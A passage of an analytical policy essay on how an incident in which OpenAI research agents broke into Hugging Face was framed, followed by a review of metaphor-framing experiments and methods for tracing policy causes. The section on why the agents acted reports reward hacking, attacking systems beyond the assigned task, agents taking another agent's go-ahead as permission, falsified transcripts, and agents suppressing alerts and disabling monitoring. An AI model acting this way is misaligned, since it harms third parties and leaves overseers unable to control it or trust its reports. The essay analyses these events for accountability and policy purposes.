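People also disagreed about what caused the incident. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told Congress that it resulted from decisions OpenAI made in developing and testing its system. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as the work of AI "civilizations", critics said he was drawing attention away from the company. Fortune (2026) agreed with them about accountability but said the comparison helped non-experts see why the attack mattered. Treating the agents as a civilisation makes the event sound like an intentional act by the machines, whereas a plaintiff would much rather describe it as negligence by the company.

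Hugging Face, the obvious private claimant, took a softer line. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence and for the release of the attack's details, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

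### Public health: good data and almost no response

The Decoder reported that METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents, which was the closest thing to a public-health response. METR can't make companies cooperate. California law may have required OpenAI to report the incident to the state's emergency office, but the public can't check whether it did.

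The same events could be counted as one break-in, 700 attacking agents or the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed. The known extent of the incident also kept changing. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) mentioned nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since discovered, and TechSpot described a Reuters report of unauthorised agent messages on more than ten other websites. That activity was closer to spam than to hacking. A single entry in an incident database for all of it would hide most of what an epidemiologist wants to know.

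Yet the published reports contain something that news-based databases usually lack, which is information about exposure. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks accounted for 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

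Contact with other agents mattered too. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack soon joined in. A health official would see both the impossible task and contact with agents that were already misbehaving as risk factors.

OpenAI also tested a precaution by running the models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. With these in place, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Nobody outside the company has repeated this, and the result might not hold for a different test. Still, harm reduction depends on this kind of figure, which neither a kill switch nor a damages claim would have produced.

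The company also had near misses to learn from. Staff saw forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. A rule requiring OpenAI to report near misses to a regulator would have depended on the same staff recognising them.

### Arms control: commentary, but no clear link to the talks

There is no clear evidence that the incident influenced the US–China channel. The channel came two months later, but the two governments had agreed in May, before the break-in, to hold AI safety talks.

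Analysts did discuss the US-China rivalry. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese model had helped with the defence. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticised Washington and Beijing for spending the week arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the more important news was what a model had done. According to ChinaTalk, a newspaper published by China's science ministry ran a report that drew on the investigations and Western coverage. None of this was a proposal for a treaty or a warning system.

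Chip controls would have been little help, because the agents were running on the computers of a well-known American company, and inspectors who counted its chips would have found nothing wrong. An incident channel is more relevant, but timing would have been a serious problem. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese company on 11 July and Beijing had asked Washington about it the next day. American officials could have truthfully denied knowing about the attack, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July. If they had then changed their account, Beijing might not have believed either version.

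### Why the agents acted as they did

Officials mostly asked how the agents escaped, who was responsible and why nobody noticed. None of the four frames naturally leads people to ask why software that OpenAI had given a narrow task would attack another company to complete it. An intelligence officer can defend against an intruder, and a court can find a company negligent, without knowing how training shaped the agents' behaviour.

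OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in a way its makers did not intend. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded some of this cheating. The hacking test then gave them tasks that may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up.

This explains the cheating better than the cooperation. Wijk and colleagues found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores so that others could learn from the results. An agent concerned only with its own reward would not do that. Wijk and colleagues attribute the behavior partly to a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI suspects that some models were trained to work in teams and carried that behavior into situations where it was not wanted.

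Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical but took part anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission. A few refused, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." No one has yet explained why some agents refused while most in the same position joined in.

The main evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced their actions. The records of those actions are not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues checked.

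OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research have done most of the published work on these questions, but METR and Redwood had less access than OpenAI. Their researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. Their scope did not include earlier incidents during training, where the behaviour probably began. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers said they had noted any important removals.

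OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It has also extended its monitoring to the kind of test involved in the incident. That monitoring may not be reliable, because according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Independent researchers would need to study the research model and its training to check OpenAI's explanation. The company has encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it, which is a sensible precaution but makes the explanation harder to test.

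## Do frames cause the choice of tools or justify it afterwards?

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress who saw a security problem proposed a kill switch, and attorneys general who saw deception went to court. This is consistent with descriptions influencing which tools people choose. But legislators respond to most problems with bills, and attorneys general with lawsuits, so they may have picked the description to suit the tool. Experiments can separate the two possibilities, at least for ordinary readers, because the experimenter decides who reads which description.

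### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (*Metaphors We Think With*, 2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what the city should do. Two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police and longer sentences) and reform (such as reducing poverty and improving schools).

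Among students who read "beast", 74% mainly proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read "virus". The metaphor shifted the share by 18 percentage points, but most students in both groups favored enforcement. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence, and most credited the crime figures.

In an online version with 253 Americans, the text differed by a single word, and 71% of "beast" readers proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of "virus" readers. Many people had written only that the city needed more police, so the researchers also asked what police officers were for. Some answered that officers prevent crime or educate young people. When the researchers counted those answers as reform, enforcement fell to 59% for "beast" and 37% for "virus", so whether most "virus" readers favored enforcement depends on how the answers are counted. In another version, 178 people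 chose one of four topics to investigate, and only 40% of "beast" readers and 22% of "virus" readers picked police or prisons.

The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, or when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by influencing how people interpret what follows. If so, whoever describes a problem first has an advantage.

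Later results were much weaker. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and none of them found an effect. The experiments compared the "beast" and "virus" descriptions of crime with a neutral version that called it a "problem". Participants ranked five policies, a method taken from *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), which had found an effect. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, participants put an average of 1.05 enforcement policies in their top two for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

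Reading about crime changed people's opinions, whichever word they saw. In the American experiment that measured opinions beforehand, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. The facts in the report, or just its topic, seem to have mattered more than the metaphor.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes, differently. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated the schemes 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted the schemes as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, combined part of the Steen data with a new experiment, and found that 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement. Under the old count, "virus" readers had chosen enforcement more often than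 "beast" readers.

The recount deserves some suspicion because it was done after the results were in, even though a separate group of people supplied the ratings. A new test with only two options, more patrols or better schools, is better evidence. In that test, 61.0% of "beast" readers and 53.4% of "virus" readers chose more patrols, so enforcement was again the majority choice under both words. The 7.6-point gap was just inside the usual limit for statistical significance in the paper's own test. But with 521 people, the margin of error on the gap is about 8.5 points, so the true gap could be zero. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points on the same question, whereas in 2011 the metaphor had appeared to matter more than party.

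*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* returned to open-ended questions and did find an effect. Perhaps a metaphor has more influence on which remedy people think of than on which one they prefer from a list. If so, frames would matter most while officials are still drafting options. The evidence is mixed, though, because the 2011 version with four listed topics found as large an effect as the open-ended questions did.

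### Larger reviews of framing

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of 91 experiments involving 34,783 participants. It left out the 2011 crime study because that study had no neutral version. Metaphors had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions normally vary. The effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words and 0.22 for broader metaphorical ideas, such as news coverage that treats an election as a contest of strategy.

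These effects are small. If half the public would support a policy when it is described neutrally, an effect of 0.04 would raise support to about 52%, and an effect of 0.22 would raise it to about 59%. Even these estimates may be too high, because journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers did.

Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame (0.29), than on attitudes, which include support for policies (0.10). So a frame may change whom people blame more than which policies they support.

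Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, reviewed 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds and found medium-sized effects on attitudes. These effects were small when people saw competing frames, as they do with AI, and the effects on behaviour were negligible. But experiments may use unusually mild language. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) found that the metaphors in studies of real political speech are typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments.

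### Experiments on AI

No published experiment seems to have described the same AI risk variously as an attack, an epidemic, a defective product and an arms race, and then asked people which tools they support. The closest studies each test part of the idea.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about human extinction from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). That review notes that the result doesn't show how such warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the claim that talk of extinction had distracted lawmakers. Both results count against the idea that one frame must crowd out another, though neither study randomly assigned frames to legislators.

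*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least, in every demographic group. But potential to mobilise is different from support for a licence or a reporting rule. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works.

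An American experiment from 2015, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises, found a larger difference. Support for autonomous weapons was 61% when the description said that they would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41% when it said that they would be used for attack and work no better. The two groups received different facts as well as different wording, so some of the 20-point gap may reflect a preference for weapons that work better rather than an effect of framing.

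Other surveys measure opinions without changing how AI is described. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, varied the features of proposed policies. It can show which rules people like, but not whether a frame would change their minds. In the nine countries that *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps these people feared that rivals would get it first. This is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that alarm about AI naturally leads people to want restraint.

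A proper test of the four frames would need about 7,000 people, or 1,750 for each frame. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one in the recounted crime data (34.0% against 29.6%).

Even then, a survey answer only measures what someone prefers a minute or two after reading a paragraph. The respondent doesn't have to work within a budget, a statute or the existing skills of a staff. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, as it does AI, officials and organised interests mostly decide the policy. Surveys of the public are therefore better evidence about a referendum, such as Oregon's vote on Measure 110, than about a classified test designed by an intelligence agency. They also provide little evidence about most of Maas's stages, such as invention and litigation.

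*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), an interview study of 57 AI professionals, found that they rely on frames for difficult judgements, such as who is responsible for AI's effects on society. Interviews cannot show whether those frames changed anyone's decisions.

### Four other explanations

People who already want a tool may choose whatever description is most likely to get it. The opioid lawsuits, in which governments called the epidemic a public nuisance largely because that claim suited them better than ordinary product liability, are good evidence for this. Trippenbach and colleagues offer an example from AI. They want rules that reduce AI's risks, including extinction, and they recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and mental health because those subjects move people.

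A tool can also have supporters who look for problems it could solve. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons named such groups "instrument constituencies" in a 2014 study of emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. American economists and regulators developed the idea for local air pollution, and Congress adopted it for acid rain in 1990. Economists, brokers and officials who understood permit markets, and whose careers depended on them, then promoted the tool for carbon dioxide. Something similar may explain why government evaluators kept running much the same hacking and weapons tests when their institutes changed "safety" to "security" in their names or dropped the word.

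Existing laws and agencies limit what a government can build, whatever the frame. Congress wrote the Harrison Act of 1914 as a tax partly because it doubted that the Constitution let it regulate medicine directly. As a result, tax officials ended up deciding how doctors could treat addiction. Britain and the United States both adopted a security frame for AI testing, so the frame alone cannot explain why Britain's research institute publishes many of its findings while the National Security Agency (NSA) keeps its test secret.

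Finally, a shocking event can force a change. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Within months Congress passed a drug bill that had made little progress for years. Its main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. But thalidomide's problem was safety, which an earlier law already covered, and the American regulator had never approved the drug. So the disaster explains the law's timing much better than its content.

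The evidence for AI looks similar so far. Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of AI-related suicides in late August 2025. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that somebody had the idea for it before the admission.

### What the order of events can reveal

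Each explanation predicts a different sequence.

| Explanation | Expected order | Strong evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The frame causes the choice | New description, then support for a new tool | People with the same interests as before change their preferred tool |
| Interests choose the frame | Goal, then description | Internal papers that try out several descriptions for one demand |
| An instrument constituency promotes its tool | Tool, then problem | An earlier proposal for the same tool, aimed at another problem |
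| Existing agencies and laws set limits | Agency or law, then tool | Drafts that drop an option because no agency could carry it out |
| A shocking event forces the change | Event, then rapid adoption | A stalled proposal that passes soon after the event |

Process tracing is a method for testing such explanations within a single case. The researcher puts drafts, emails, minutes and interviews in order and considers how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. For example, the strikes on alleged drug boats began before President Trump declared fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, so the declaration cannot have caused them to begin.

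Other evidence only changes the odds. Suppose a government sets up an AI testing agency on security grounds, and a researcher thinks it equally likely that the security frame or an instrument constituency was responsible. She then finds a three-year-old memo that proposes the same agency as a way to help exporters. She judges that such a memo would turn up in 60% of cases in which a constituency was responsible and 10% of cases in which the frame was. The probability that it was the constituency rises from 50% to

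0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

The 60% and 10% are judgements, and another researcher might choose different figures. Several explanations can also be true at once, as with the 1962 drug law, which needed both a disaster and a bill already in Congress.

Framing and interests are the hardest pair to separate, because a lobby can spread a description for years before it asks for the tool, so dates won't help much. A researcher would need to find people who gained nothing from the new tool but came to support it after they accepted a new description of the problem. Internal records might reveal such people. For Executive Order 14409, it would help to know who first proposed a threshold based only on hacking, what reason they gave, and whether they had already chosen the NSA to apply it. Some of the answers may be in the draft the president rejected in May 2026 or in the records the government has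 refused to release.

### Working with several frames on purpose

Officials can examine their frames without settling what caused them. In *Frame Reflection* (1994), Donald Schön and Martin Rein of MIT studied policy disputes that facts don't resolve because each side's frame influences which facts it takes seriously. They distinguished the frames people use in argument from those implicit in laws and daily routines. For example, American officials called methadone a treatment, but supervised doses and registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration implied that patients were potential criminals.

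Schön and Rein wanted the parties to a dispute to examine their own frames, and the interests behind them, while working on a policy together. In the hospital case, the health official wants companies to report every failure, and the lawyer wants those reports as evidence. If each understood why the other cared, they might agree to keep voluntary safety reports out of court but leave ordinary company records open to victims, as American hospitals do.

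The method requires a lot of trust. A company facing billions of dollars in claims has little reason to admit doubts about its own position to the people suing it. Schön and Rein's evidence for the method also comes from a handful of case studies, so it is hard to know how often it would work.

The Australian political scientist Carol Bacchi starts from the remedy. In *Analysing Policy* (2009), she argues that every proposal implies a view of the problem, which one can work out by reading the proposal backwards. Her six questions are roughly these:

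1. What problem does the policy imply?
2. What assumptions does that view depend on?
3. How did people come to see the problem this way?
4. What does this view leave out, and how else could people see the problem?
5. What effects does it have, including on the people it describes?
6. Who spreads and defends it, and how could others challenge it?

California's SB 53 requires reports of serious AI incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition implies that the main problem is rare disasters involving the largest models. The law also relies on developers to notice what goes wrong. It leaves out harm to one chatbot user at a time, and its report form has no field for the number of users a model has. A legislator who wanted to challenge this view of the problem could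 start by adding that field.

Bacchi's questions are useful for finding omissions like these, but they cannot show that a frame caused a policy, because the analyst infers the frame from the policy. Bacchi also tells analysts to apply the questions to their own proposals.

A government can also combine tools from several frames. To reduce road deaths in the United States, police arrest drunk drivers, a regulator sets standards for cars, courts make manufacturers pay for defects, and a national database records every fatal crash. Deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads and emergency medicine contributed to the decline, so the figures don't prove that the combination was responsible, but they do suggest that the approaches can work side by side.

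The main objection to combined frames is that they blur responsibility. Suppose a government agency tests a model for hacking, the developer files its incident reports with a separate office, and the model then helps someone attack a hospital. The developer can tell the court that it cooperated with the test. The agency can reply that it never certified the model as safe, and the incident office can say that it only collects reports. Opioid manufacturers made a similar argument, pointing out that regulators had approved their drugs and doctors had prescribed them.

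This is a serious problem when several bodies share one decision, such as whether a company may release a model, but less so when each has a separate job. After a plane crash in the United States, one agency investigates the cause, another decides whether the aircraft type may keep flying, and the courts decide what the airline or manufacturer owes. A law that combines AI oversight tools could likewise name the body that can stop a release, and state that passing its test does not protect the developer from a lawsuit. Developers would object that they could follow every rule and still have to pay damages, but American carmakers already face that risk, since meeting a federal safety standard does not generally protect them from claims over a defective design.
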